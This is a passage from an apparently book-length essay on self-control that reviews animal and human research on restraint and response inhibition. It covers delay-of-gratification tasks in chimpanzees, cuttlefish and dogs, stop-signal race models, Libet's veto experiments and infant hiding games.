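Learning could also explain the result. A chimpanzee that happened to pick up a toothbrush while it could reach the sweets would have ended up with more of them, and over many trials it might have learned to pick one up in that situation. When the sweets were out of reach, playing with a toothbrush would not have brought it more sweets. The chimpanzee could have learned when to pick up a toothbrush without learning anything about its own urge to eat.

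The toys may instead have made waiting more pleasant without making the sweets less tempting. Someone with a good novel will stay longer in a queue, even though she wants what is at the end just as much. This would explain the longer waits but not, by itself, why the chimpanzees played more when the sweets were within reach.

A later experiment fits the simpler explanations slightly better. In *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*, two chimpanzees waited while sweets accumulated for both of them, and either one could end the wait. The researchers expected chimpanzees that shared an enclosure to distract themselves by grooming and playing with each other, as they had with toys, but the chimpanzees didn't. If they understood that keeping busy helps, one might expect them to use any pleasant activity. But the companion could also grab the sweets first, which would make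 it hard to relax while grooming it.

It would help to know whether a chimpanzee ever prepares for temptation. Suppose it had to fetch its toys from another room before the sweets began to fall, when it wasn't yet agitated. If it fetched them when the sweets were going to be within reach but not when they were going to be behind a barrier, agitation couldn't explain the difference. If it did so the first time it faced a new kind of food, and chose toys it had never had with sweets before, learning about particular toys couldn't explain it either. We would then have good reason to think that it expected to be tempted.

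It is easier to infer that an animal is aware of an urge when its behaviour shows the urge. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment*, low-ranking chimpanzees could pull a rope that released food onto a seesaw. If the seesaw was tilted towards a side that a dominant chimpanzee could also reach, they were better off turning it first. Eight of the ten did this when turning it was easy, but only four did when they had to walk past the rope to get to the seesaw. Some of them touched the rope without pulling it, turned the seesaw and then released the food.

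A chimpanzee that puts its hand on the rope and takes it off again appears to be holding itself back. The researchers suggest that it stopped its first impulse after looking at the seesaw and the other chimpanzee. But they also compare its behaviour to that of chimpanzees whose hands waver between pictures on a touchscreen, which happens more often when the choice is difficult. A hand on the rope may therefore mean that the chimpanzee was about to pull, in which case letting go was restraint, or that it hadn't made up its mind.

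Some philosophers of action distinguish reason-directed action, in which a creature responds to something that is in fact a reason for it, from reason-considered action, in which it also thinks about the reason as one. A woman driving home while talking to a passenger turns left at the church because that is the way home, without thinking about that reason. These philosophers hold that chimpanzees are capable of reason-directed action even if they never consider a reason, and even if they turn out to have no beliefs of the kind we report in sentences. They add that chimpanzees have their own way of solving the problems they face, and that we shouldn't regard it as a defective version of ours.

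On this view, a chimpanzee could pick up a toothbrush because doing so helps it leave the sweets alone, without ever considering that it helps. This is also a reasonable account of much of what people do. The chimpanzee's restraint would be more than trained inhibition, because the animal would be responding to a reason it had at the time. Whether the restraint was deliberate would still depend on whether the chimpanzee noticed its urge, and playing with the toys doesn't show whether it did.

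### Cuttlefish that leave the prawn

Cuttlefish, like apes, can wait for a better reward, which suggests that waiting may not need a mind much like ours. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than five hundred million years ago. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a cuttlefish faced two clear chambers. One held a piece of raw king prawn, which it could eat at once. The other held a live grass shrimp, which it preferred, but this chamber opened only after a delay and only if the cuttlefish had left the prawn alone.

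The delay started at ten seconds. It grew after each success, according to Hakai Magazine, and The Conversation reports that it did so in ten-second steps. All six cuttlefish waited for the shrimp at some delays. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021) reports that their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* mentions two more that refused to take part.

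The researchers also put the shrimp in a chamber that never opened. The cuttlefish then ate the prawn without waiting, which suggests that the sight of a live shrimp wasn't enough to distract them from the prawn. They seem to have left the prawn alone only when doing so would get them the shrimp.

The cuttlefish probably waited in order to get the shrimp, but we know less about how much the prawn tempted them. A woman who prefers coffee to tea may leave a cup of tea untouched while her coffee brews, without having to restrain herself. The cuttlefish ate the prawn when nothing better was available, so they liked it to some extent, and they gave up on the shrimp when the delay got long enough. But a cuttlefish that gave up at 60 seconds may have found the prawn harder and harder to resist until then, or it may have felt no pull towards the prawn until the wait for the shrimp began to seem too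 long. Cuttlefish also hunt by lying camouflaged until prey comes near, so keeping still near food may come easily to them.

Schnell and colleagues also taught the cuttlefish that one of two signals meant food, then switched which one did. The cuttlefish that had waited longest learned better. Perhaps whatever lets a cuttlefish leave a prawn alone also lets it drop a response that no longer works. But with only six animals, one or two fast learners could produce the whole pattern.

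### Thirty-six species

In the largest comparison of this sort, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues gave 567 animals of 36 species two short tasks, neither of which tested waiting. The first came from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who repeatedly hid a toy under one box and then moved it to another while a baby watched. Babies under about ten months kept looking under the first box, as National Geographic's *This is how you study the evolution of animal intelligence* explains. MacLean and colleagues used food and a row of three cups. An animal learned to find food under cup A, at one end, and then saw the experimenter move it to cup C, at the other. The squirrels and gerbils tended to go back to cup A, according to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014).

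In the second task, animals learned to get food out of an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the side. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and an animal that reached straight for the food bumped into the wall.

Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted their scores better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species that ate a wider variety of foods also did better, but species that lived in larger groups didn't.

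Beran praised the scale of the work but denied that it was about self-control. An animal that reaches into the side of the cylinder gives up nothing, because reaching straight ahead would not get it even a smaller piece of food. It only has to stop a movement that doesn't work. The error with the cups may not even involve an urge, since a gerbil that goes back to cup A may have failed to notice the move or forgotten it.

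*Self-control has a social role in primates*, published about a decade later, uses the same scores to argue that only monkeys and apes can inhibit such responses. An animal choosing at random among the three cups would be right a third of the time, and only monkeys and apes did clearly better than this. But the test for birds covered only three species, so it could easily have missed a real ability. Random choice is also an odd standard because the experimenters had trained these animals to go to cup A. An animal that overcame this training on one trial in three would score the same as one that chose at random.

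Findings from other birds complicate both conclusions. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that crows and their close relatives do better on the cylinder task than most other species, although their brains are far smaller than those of apes. Parrots do poorly on it at first and improve with practice, yet they are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward. This suggests that the two tasks don't depend on a single ability.

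Waiting times can mislead as well. Beran describes Jeffrey Stevens's analysis of thirteen primate species, in which those with larger bodies and brains, longer lives and larger ranges waited longer for food. Neither brain size relative to the body nor the size of social groups predicted how long they waited. A large animal uses up its energy more slowly than a small one, so a minute without food matters less to it. A gorilla that waits longer than a marmoset may therefore have had less to resist. To compare their restraint, we would also need to know how much each of them wanted the food at the time.

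### Pointing to the smaller pile

Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson found a task that chimpanzees couldn't do even though it involved no waiting. In *Responses to Quantity* (1995), a chimpanzee saw two dishes with different numbers of sweets and pointed to one. The experimenter gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to the one that had pointed, so it had to point to the smaller pile to get the larger one. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger pile, although they could see the result each time.

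These chimpanzees had learned Arabic numerals, so Boysen and Berntson replaced the sweets with numerals. A chimpanzee that pointed to the 2 rather than the 6 would now get six sweets. The chimpanzees did this straight away, but went back to pointing to the larger amount when the sweets returned. In *Quantity-Based Interference and Symbolic Representations in Chimpanzees* (1996), Boysen, Berntson and two colleagues reported the same contrast in five chimpanzees, which failed to choose the smaller pile of sweets to get the larger reward but immediately began to choose the smaller number when shown numerals.

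The chimpanzees must have understood the rule in some way, because they followed it with numerals. They apparently failed with sweets because the sweets attracted them too strongly. Their inclination worked against what they wanted, as it did for Hershberger's chicks, which drove their food away by running toward it. But the chimpanzees seem to have pointed despite knowing what pointing did, whereas the chicks may never have learned what running did.

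Symbols may have removed the chimpanzees' need for self-control rather than given them more of it. Someone on a diet finds it easier to order a salad from a printed menu than to pass a trolley of cakes, but we wouldn't say the menu had strengthened his will. Similarly, if a chimpanzee felt no pull toward the numeral 6, it needed no restraint to point to the 2.

The return of the mistake supports this reading. A chimpanzee that could think of the sweets as "two" and "six" while looking at them could have used the rule it already knew. Either the chimpanzees didn't think of the sweets that way or doing so didn't help. Paul could redescribe a punch while his arm was tense, but the chimpanzees did better only when someone else changed what was in front of them.

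Other experiments suggest that the kind of symbol matters. The chimpanzees waited no better for a growing pile of tokens, which they could later exchange for food, than for a growing pile of food. Perhaps chimpanzees are drawn to large quantities of anything valuable, including tokens, and numerals help because a 6 on a card looks no bigger than a 2.

Hiding the food doesn't always stop animals from choosing the larger amount. *How the great apes* (Vlamings, 2006) describes tamarins, small South American monkeys, that kept choosing the hand with more food after the experimenter had closed both hands. They remembered which hand held more. When two colours stood for the different amounts, the tamarins began to choose the colour for the smaller amount, but only if choosing the other colour got them nothing. In the usual task, an animal that points to the larger pile still gets the smaller one,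 and those few sweets may be enough to keep it pointing to the larger pile. Squirrel monkeys also did no better when the experimenters hid the food or increased the penalty for mistakes.

The results with numerals show that an animal can know how to get what it wants and still be unable to do it while the food is in view. But an animal doesn't need words or numerals to pass up food for something better. Cuttlefish have neither, and they can leave a prawn alone for a minute or two.

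### Dogs that look away

Dogs can also wait for better food. *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success* compared dogs waiting for a food they preferred with dogs waiting for a larger amount. The dogs waiting for the preferred food waited longer. In that group, dogs that kept further from the bowls, lay down or looked away from the food succeeded more often.

Children who cover their eyes or put their heads down on their arms also wait longer than those who handle the marshmallow or look at it. A dog that turns its head away may be doing so for the same reason. But the dogs weren't tested with a barrier in front of the food, as the chimpanzees were, so we can't tell whether they looked away more when there was something to resist. A dog might also lie down, look around the room and wait a long time because it wasn't very hungry.

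In *Self-Control Without a "Self"?* (2010), Holly Miller, Zentall and colleagues tested whether holding back tires a dog. They compared making trained dogs sit and stay for ten minutes with keeping them in a cage for the same time, where the dogs couldn't wander off but didn't have to restrain themselves. The dogs then got a toy that used to give them food when they worked at it but could no longer be opened. They gave up on it sooner after sitting still, but a sugary drink removed this difference.

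Miller and colleagues compared the dogs' behavior with a well-known finding about people, that someone who has just used self-control on one task has less of it for the next. If the dogs' effort drew on the same kind of supply as ours, sitting still would have been an act of restraint that used up some of their self-control, as keeping his hands in his lap uses up some of Paul's.

Later studies have cast serious doubt on the human finding. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, combined new experiments from more than twenty laboratories and found an effect close to zero. Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2016), in *The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower*, found little good evidence that sugar restores people's self-control. Miller's dogs may still have given up sooner, but these results weaken the explanation that dogs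 share the effect with humans, since humans may not have it.

A simpler possible explanation is that the dogs' trained inhibition carried over from one situation to the next. A person had wanted them to keep still for ten minutes, and they may have remained a little subdued when the toy appeared, much as children stay quiet for a while after leaving a church. This doesn't explain the effect of the sugar, but that result needs to be replicated before anyone tries hard to explain it.

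The idea of a common supply also suggests that a dog that is good at one kind of restraint should be good at others. Bray, MacLean and Hare tested this in *Context specificity of inhibitory control in dogs* (2014). They used the cups, the cylinder, and a task in which a dog had to ignore a person who offered better food but never handed it over, and go to a person who handed over worse food. The dogs as a group managed all three tasks, but a dog's score on one was almost unrelated to its scores on the others. Brucks and colleagues found similarly little correlation across a larger set of tasks in *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks* (2017).

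One should be careful with such results, because unreliable tests hide real connections. If two abilities correlate at r, and two tests measure them with reliabilities a and b, the scores will on average correlate at only

r × √(a × b)

A reliability of 1 means that a dog would get the same score every time it took the test. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.3 and the traits they measure had a true correlation of 0.6, the scores would correlate at only 0.18. A correlation that small would be hard to distinguish from zero with a few dozen dogs. A test that gives each dog only a few trials may well have a reliability as low as 0.3.

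A dog's ability to leave something alone probably depends a good deal on what it has learned about that thing in that kind of place. The simplest reading is that dogs have no single power of restraint that they apply to every temptation, which is close to what Hurley meant by islands of practical rationality. An owner who has taught her terrier to wait at its bowl while she counts to sixty has therefore learned very little about what it will do when a toddler grabs its collar.

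## People who stop on a signal and people who stop by choice

The terrier and Paul differ in species, upbringing and language, so it is hard to tell which of these explains any difference in how they hold back. Psychologists can avoid this difficulty by comparing trained and deliberate stopping in the same person. They can train her to stop at a signal until she hardly thinks about it, and at other times let her choose whether to stop. They can also ask her what she was about to do, although her answers are less conclusive than one might hope.

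### A race between pressing and stopping

In the stop-signal task, a participant sees an arrow and presses the matching left or right key as fast as she can. On about a quarter of the trials, a second signal, such as a tone, follows the arrow and means she should not press. She can usually stop if this signal comes soon after the arrow, but not if it comes just before her finger moves.

When she does stop, there is no movement for the experimenter to time. Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the ability to inhibit thought and action*, found a way around this by treating the task as a race. The arrow starts a process that ends in a press, the tone starts another that ends in stopping, and whichever finishes first determines what happens. The participant stops if

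T(go) > D + T(stop)

where T(go) is the time she would take to press, D is the delay between the arrow and the tone, and T(stop) is the time she needs to stop once the tone has sounded.

Suppose stopping always takes her 250 milliseconds. On ten trials without a tone she presses after 380, 410, 430, 450, 490, 510, 530, 560, 610 and 630 milliseconds, which averages 500. If a tone had sounded on those trials, the model says that this would have happened:

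| Delay before the tone (ms) | Stopping finishes at (ms) | Presses she fails to stop | Their average time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 400 | 1 in 10 | 380 |
| 250 | 500 | 5 in 10 | 432 |
| 350 | 600 | 8 in 10 | 470 |

Experimenters estimate the stopping time by varying the delay before the stop signal. A computer lengthens the delay by 50 milliseconds each time the participant stops and shortens it by the same amount each time she fails, until she stops on about half of the trials. At that point, the processes of responding and stopping finish at about the same time on average. If her average response time is 500 milliseconds and the average delay is 250, stopping must take about 500 − 250 = 250 milliseconds.

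This subtraction is easy but can mislead. Suppose her attention wanders once, and her slowest press takes 1,130 milliseconds rather than 630. Her average rises to 550, and the estimate of her stopping time rises to 300, although she stops as fast as before. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends ranking the responses instead. If she fails to stop on 45% of the tone trials and has made 200 ordinary responses, the researcher takes the 90th fastest and subtracts the average delay. In the example with ten responses and a failure rate of one half, the fifth fastest is 490, so the estimate is 240 whether or not her attention wandered.

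The model also assumes that the tone doesn't change how fast she would have pressed. If that is right, the presses she fails to stop should be faster than her usual ones, because only the slow ones leave time to stop. The table shows that they are faster. But *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021), which Logan co-wrote, showed that the assumption often fails when the tone follows very soon after the arrow. Estimates that include many short delays are therefore doubtful.

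A participant can also stop more often without getting better at stopping. If the woman in the example pressed 100 milliseconds later on every trial, a tone at 250 milliseconds would come too late for only one press in ten instead of five in ten. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) points out that people do slow down this way. If the terrier snaps less often than it used to, it may likewise have become slower to snap, perhaps with age, which would give the same restraining process more time to work.

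The participant may not be giving up an intention when she hears the tone. She may have intended all along to press unless a tone sounded, just as the woman at the kerb intended to cross when the light changed. In that case she carries out her intention by stopping. But her finger may already be moving, and the task measures how long she takes to stop it.

### Monkeys that cancel a glance

Monkeys can do this task with their eyes. In *A Preparatory Cranial Potential for Saccadic Eye Movements in Macaque Monkeys*, two macaques completed 33,816 trials over 29 sessions. A monkey looked at a spot in the middle of a screen until the spot went dark and a target appeared to one side, and it got a drink for looking at the target. On about 40% of the trials, the middle spot lit up again after a short delay, which meant the monkey should keep its eyes there. The monkeys usually took about a quarter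 of a second to look at a target, so they had little time to cancel.

Researchers have recorded from single cells in monkeys' brains during this task. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* sets two conditions for saying that a cell helps control whether the eyes move. The cell must fire differently when the monkey looks than when it cancels the look, and the difference must appear before the stopping time has run out. A cell that changed later could only be reflecting a decision already made. In the frontal eye field, an area near the front of the brain, cells that respond only to the sight of the target failed this test. Cells that fire when the eyes move or stay fixed passed it, both there and in the superior colliculus, deeper in the brain.

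These recordings were puzzling because the cells affect one another, whereas Logan and Cowan's two processes run independently. *Inhibitory control in mind and brain* (Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues, 2007) showed that a simple network of competing units could behave almost as if its units were independent. In this model, the stopping unit has no effect on the moving unit for most of the stopping time, then suppresses it strongly and briefly at the end.

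An animal without language can cancel a movement that its brain has already begun to prepare, and the same equation describes the monkey and the person. But we learn little from this about whether the monkey has a reason for stopping. The experimenter told the person in one sentence what the tone meant, and she could repeat it. The monkey learned by being rewarded with drinks, which could have made the spot a signal that suppresses looking, or could have taught the monkey to expect a drink if it kept its eyes still. The race would run the same way in either case, because Logan and Cowan's theory describes what happens once stopping has begun, whatever began it. The theory also applies when a person starts to stop because she notices her own mistake, as when a typist feels her finger going to the wrong key.

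### When practice does the stopping

In the usual stop-signal task, any arrow may come with a tone, so a participant can't learn to stop at the sight of a particular arrow. In the related go/no-go task, some items always mean "press" and others always mean "don't press". Verbruggen and Logan (2008), in *Automatic and controlled response inhibition*, suspected that with practice, people would begin to stop automatically when they saw the "don't press" items.

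In the first experiment, sixteen people saw words on a screen. Some had to press the space bar if a word named a living thing and do nothing if it didn't, while others had the opposite rule or judged whether the thing was bigger than a basketball. They saw each of 32 words sixteen times. Then the rule switched, so people who had pressed for living things now had to press for non-living ones. If "spoon" had become linked with not pressing, those people should now be slower to press for it than for a non-living word they hadn't seen before.

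At first they were faster with the old words, probably because they already knew which ones named living things. From the second block of trials after the change, they were about 30 milliseconds slower with them. Averaged over all three blocks, the difference just missed statistical significance, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence.

The second experiment dealt with the problem of familiarity by testing people only on words they had already seen. Twenty-four people practised one judgment for twenty blocks and then switched to the other. Someone who had been pressing for living things might now have to press for anything smaller than a computer screen. For her, "mouse" still meant "press", while "spoon" had changed from "don't press" to "press". She had seen both words equally often, and the question was equally new for both.

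| | Words that used to mean "don't press" (ms) | Comparison words (ms) | Slowing (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, first block after the change | 566 | 590 | −24 |
| Experiment 1, second block | 565 | 535 | 30 |
| Experiment 1, third block | 546 | 517 | 29 |
| Experiment 2 | 576 | 547 | 29 |

People may have been slow with "spoon" because they had learned to stop at it, or only because they had never learned to press for it, as they had for "mouse". To test this, Verbruggen and Logan compared how quickly people improved. Responses to words like "spoon" sped up less over the two blocks after the switch than responses had over the first two blocks of the experiment, when nobody had learned anything about the words. Something from training seems to have been slowing people down. Words like "mouse" showed no such difference, so getting used to the task doesn't explain the smaller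 improvement.

The slowing is only about a twentieth of the response time, and people in the second experiment still pressed on 98% of the trials that called for it. The learning delayed presses but hardly ever prevented them. Even when people had practised withholding a press for a word twenty times, a new instruction was enough to make them press for it.

### Learning to stop or learning what to expect

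Later experiments cast doubt on whether people in such tasks link a word directly with stopping, which would make it a little like the light that suppressed a dog's salivation. They may learn only that a stop signal usually comes with that word. *Should I Stop or Should I Go?* describes an experiment in which people sorted words into living and non-living and had to withhold their response if a signal appeared below the word. People were better at stopping for words that always came with the signal than for words that came with it half the time. But when the words from the first group later appeared without the signal, people responded to them just as fast as to the others. A word such as "hawk" seemed to have prepared people to notice the signal without itself making them stop.

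In *Does Learning Influence the Detection of Signals in a Response-Inhibition Task?*, Best and Verbruggen (2019) tested whether learning helps people detect signals to withhold a response. They made the signals for particular items appear in particular places. People learned which items went with withholding a response but not where the signals would appear. This counts against the researchers' own proposal that learning always works by helping people detect the signal. Still, someone can expect a signal without knowing where it will appear.

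People may also notice the pairing and slow down on purpose. A woman who realises that "hawk" usually means "stop" may wait a moment when she sees it, in case the signal comes. In *Instructed and Acquired Contingencies in Response-Inhibition Tasks*, Best, McLaren and Verbruggen (2019) told one group which items went with stopping and told another group nothing about the pairings. Both groups were slower with those items, and when asked afterwards, both had expectations about the signals that matched the actual pairings. Since the second group had worked out the pairings for themselves, some of their slowing may have been caution rather than automatic inhibition. But they may not have used these expectations during the task, or may have formed them only when asked.

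Suppression is hard to tell from expectation even in people who can talk, as it was in the terrier. One way to separate the two would be to make people answer very quickly, as Hardwick and colleagues did in their work on habits. If "hawk" still slowed people when they had no time to act on what they expected, automatic inhibition would be the better explanation.

### Deciding not to move

*Grin and bear it!* distinguishes stopping in response to an outside signal from stopping by one's own decision, which it calls "internal inhibition". Internal inhibition is much harder to study because the experimenter doesn't know when the person decides, and a person who decides not to move gives the experimenter no movement to measure.

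In the 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet made the best-known attempt to compare the timing of the urge to move with brain activity. He asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it, while electrodes recorded their brain and muscle activity. They watched a spot going round a clock face and said afterwards where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. *The Compass of Commitment* describes the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that builds up in the brain before such movements. On Libet's usual figures, the readiness potential began about half a second before the movement, while people placed the urge only about a fifth of a second before the movement.

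The brain seemed to have begun the movement before the person wanted to move. But Libet thought she could still cancel it in the remaining tenth of a second or so. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* illustrates this veto with someone who feels an urge to hit another person and stops himself, which is very nearly what Paul did.

To study the veto, Libet and his colleagues asked people to prepare to move when the spot reached a certain point, but then not to move. Their brain activity built up much as it did before a real movement, then levelled off about a fifth of a second before the set time. However, these people knew from the start that they weren't going to move, so it is hard to see how they could have intended to. They had prepared a movement without having decided to make it. Some participants also said that they had felt spontaneous urges to move and let them pass, but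 the experimenters had only these reports as evidence, and no movement to align with the recordings.

Libet's view of the veto itself is harder to accept. He thought a person's conscious control might not depend on earlier brain activity in the way her urge did. *Predict or classify* rejects this and assigns the veto to particular brain networks. That seems right, since otherwise we would need a reason to think deciding not to move is a completely different kind of event from deciding to move.

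The readiness potential may not be a decision to move either. In *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012), Schurger and colleagues argued that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that people with no reason to move at a particular moment tend to move when it drifts high. Averaging the activity before many such movements produces what looks like a steady build-up. Some experiments cited in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* also found no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. If this is right, we may learn little from Libet's recordings about choices like Paul's, because Paul cared a great deal about whether he hit his brother.

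### Choosing when to cancel

In *To Do or Not to Do* (2007), Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard asked people in a brain scanner to prepare to press a key at a moment of their own choosing. Participants also chose some trials on which to cancel the press at the last moment. They used a clock to report when they had felt the intention to press. An area in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes was more active when they cancelled than when they went ahead. *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states* contrasts choosing to cancel with stopping on an outside signal, which researchers have usually linked to an area further back.

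Later work makes it less likely that a brain scan could tell trained stopping from chosen stopping. In the marble task, a marble rolls down a slope on a screen, and people sometimes choose whether to press a key to stop it. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, gave the same people this task and the stop-signal task, so the two kinds of stopping could be compared directly. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* reports that studies using the marble task linked chosen stopping to areas at the sides of the frontal lobes and further back in the brain. Schel and colleagues also linked it to the area usually associated with stopping on a signal.

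Brass and Haggard's participants had also agreed beforehand to cancel some of their presses. A participant might have decided to cancel before a trial began and never prepared to press. She would have kept just as still as someone who really changed her mind. The experimenters had to rely on her report of when she had intended to press, and she might have remembered it poorly or given a time only because they asked for one.

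She also had nothing to gain by cancelling. *Choosing not to act* reports that people who described themselves as more impulsive chose to hold back more often in a similar task. If holding back took the kind of effort that it took Paul, one would expect them to do it less often. The researchers suggest that impulsive people can hold back well when the choice is theirs, but note that neither choice had any consequences. Perhaps an impulsive person who is free to act or hold back does whichever comes to mind first.

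### How late a movement can be cancelled

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a game to study how people cancel movements in *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), and *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the method. After a green light came on, a person waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with her foot whenever she liked. She earned points if she pressed it before the light turned red. In the first part, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used recordings from this part to train a computer to recognise the readiness potential. In the second part, the computer turned the light red when it detected that she was about to move. In the third part, she knew this and tried to be unpredictable.

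People could often cancel a movement even after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the light turned red at least about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. If it turned red later than that, they moved anyway. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, from the same group, adds that this point of no return probably varies from one trial to the next. So a brain that has started preparing a movement isn't yet committed to it. This removes one reason to think Paul's punch was inevitable once his arm had tensed.

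But a red light stopped these people, so the experiment doesn't show anyone cancelling a movement of her own accord. The figure of 200 milliseconds is also close to what the race model predicts. If stopping takes about that long, a light that comes any later won't stop the movement in time, even if nothing in the brain has passed a point of no return. Seeing the light takes up some of that time, so a person who changed her mind without a signal might be able to cancel a little later.

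*Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that people sometimes manage to stop after their muscles have begun to act, if the force hasn't passed a certain level. Someone watching would see no movement, although the person had started to make one. The same might be true of a dog whose jaw muscles tighten while its mouth stays shut.

### One kind of stopping turning into the other

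If a woman doesn't press a key, we can't tell from her finger whether she stopped at a tone, saw a word she had learned not to press for, or chose not to press. We may be able to distinguish these by finding something that affects one kind of stopping and not another. Littman and Takács (2017), in *Do all inhibitions act alike?*, showed 54 young adults unpleasant pictures before they did a stop-signal task and a go/no-go task. The pictures made them better at stopping on a signal but had little effect on whether they withheld a press in the go/no-go task, where automatic inhibition can develop. This supports the idea of two processes, but the tasks also differ in timing, because a stop signal arrives when the response is already under way, whereas an item that means "don't press" is there from the start.

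Deliberate stopping can become automatic. *Training-induced behavioral and brain plasticity in inhibitory control* describes how, as people practise withholding a response to the same items, the items themselves come to trigger the stopping that at first required attention. Verbruggen and Logan's participants began by working out whether a spoon was alive, but after twenty rounds the word "spoon" alone may have been enough to stop them. When the rule changed, they had to act deliberately again, attending to the words and pressing in spite of what they had practised.

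Paul could change in the same way. At the first lunch he sees his niece and, because of her, decides not to hit Neil. Neil is just as rude every year, and by the tenth lunch the sight of the girl may calm Paul before he feels any urge to hit him. If his wife asks why he kept quiet, he may say, "Because she was there", as he did the first time, and it would be true both times. At the first lunch he was giving his reason, but by the tenth he might only be naming what stopped him, although he could still make it his reason by thinking about it. His wife couldn't tell the difference from his behaviour, and might not be able to tell from his answer.

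## People who lack words or cannot use them

Everyone in the stopping experiments could talk, and the experimenters explained the rules to them in words. To find out what language contributed, we need people who have to hold back without it. No single group is ideal, but we can study babies who haven't learned to speak, adults who have lost most of their language after a stroke, and deaf children who have no access to a language they can use until they are several years old.

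Language might be necessary for deliberate restraint, or it might only make it easier. People might also need language to learn restraint but not to exercise it afterwards, just as many people need a teacher to learn to swim but can then swim alone.

Rakoczy (2010), in *From Thought to Language to Thought*, separates three meanings of "thinking without language". A creature may have no language at all, a child may speak but lack words for what she is thinking about, and a fluent adult may think about something without talking about it, aloud or silently. Evidence that adults can think without talking to themselves would not show that a creature with no language can think.

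### Babies who reach for the old hiding place

Piaget thought his hiding game, which MacLean and colleagues adapted for animals, showed when intentional action begins, because the baby has to remove a cover to get the toy. He thought babies start to act this way between six and twelve months of age.

*Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task* (Diamond and Goldman-Rakic, 1989) reports on 25 babies who played a hiding game every two weeks until they were a year old. The baby sat on a parent's lap in front of two wells in a table. An experimenter hid a toy in one well, covered both, and called to the baby so that she looked up, while the parent held her arms. After a few seconds the parent let go. Once the baby had found the toy in one well, the experimenter hid it in the other.

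The babies reached correctly 79% of the time when the toy went back into the well where they had just found it, but only 34% of the time when it went into the other well. Babies who guessed would be right about half the time, so something other than chance drew these babies back to the old well.

Babies who uncovered the wrong well usually still wanted the toy. From about eight months, most of them went straight on to the other well if they could. The few who were ready for the game at six and a half or seven months rarely tried the second well. Sometimes one of them lunged toward a well, looked up and gave up mid-reach, as if she had forgotten what she was after. The younger babies seem to have lost their goal, while the older ones kept it but reached the wrong way.

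Diamond (1988), in *Abilities and Neural Mechanisms Underlying AB Performance*, explains the mistake as a failure of two abilities together. The baby has to remember where the toy went and stop herself from repeating a reach that has just worked. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the mistake, because a few babies make it even when they can see the toy. In an experiment with six wells in a row, researchers moved the toy from the second well to the fifth. About two-thirds of the babies reached for the wrong well, and those who did always reached too far toward the old place, never to the sixth well. This suggests that the earlier reach influenced them, but babies also prefer to reach toward the middle of a table, which could produce the same errors.

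The sight of a toy can also lead babies to abandon a reach that has just worked. Diamond describes babies of seven or eight months who had reached through the open front of a clear box three times and got a toy. The experimenter then moved the box and the toy slightly, so that the babies saw the toy through the closed top. They reached for the top, although repeating their earlier reach would have got them the toy.

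Not everyone accepts this explanation. Longo and Bertenthal (2006) point out that babies make the mistake even when nobody hides anything, and that many recent accounts stress the effect of reaching repeatedly to one place. Other critics suggest that the game confuses babies because it is new to them. Diamond answers that babies who had played it every two weeks for six months still made the mistake, though only after longer delays. Whichever account is right, older babies manage to reach for the new place despite a pull toward the old one.

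Infants learn to do this before they can say much. At seven and a half months, a delay of about two seconds was enough to produce the mistake. At nine months it took six seconds, and at a year, when most children say only a few words, if any, it took more than ten. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic also gave the game to adult rhesus monkeys, which have no words, and healthy ones were right about 97% of the time after ten seconds. The monkey result is useful because one-year-olds may already understand some language. Dehaene-Lambertz, Flo and Pena (2020) propose that infants very early treat the words they hear as symbols for things.

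After the researchers removed part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, monkeys made the same mistake as eight-month-old babies, at the same delays. So the growth of this part of the brain, rather than of speech, may let babies succeed. But each group had only three or four monkeys, and Diamond (1991) warns in *Guidelines for the Study of Brain-Behavior Relationships During Development* that the effects of damage don't necessarily mirror the course of growth. The evidence that babies can improve without language is stronger than the evidence about what causes the improvement.

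Unlike Paul at lunch, the baby gives up nothing by reaching for the correct well, and she doesn't need to notice that she is inclined to reach for the other one.

### Children who tell themselves what to do

Children get much better at holding back between the ages of three and six, when they can already talk. Diamond reports tests of 72 children aged three to eight. In one, the child had to tap once when the experimenter tapped twice, and twice when the experimenter tapped once. In another, the child had to say "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun. The younger children tended to copy the experimenter's taps, and most children under six couldn't keep to the picture rule. Scores rose until about six and then levelled off.

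The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had already proposed that speech makes such control possible. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he argued that children first control themselves with words they have heard from others. For example, a father tells his daughter not to touch the stove. Later she says "don't touch" aloud as she walks past it, and later still she says it silently. Vygotsky thought that children's talk to themselves continued as inner speech, whereas Piaget had thought it was a sign of immaturity that died out.

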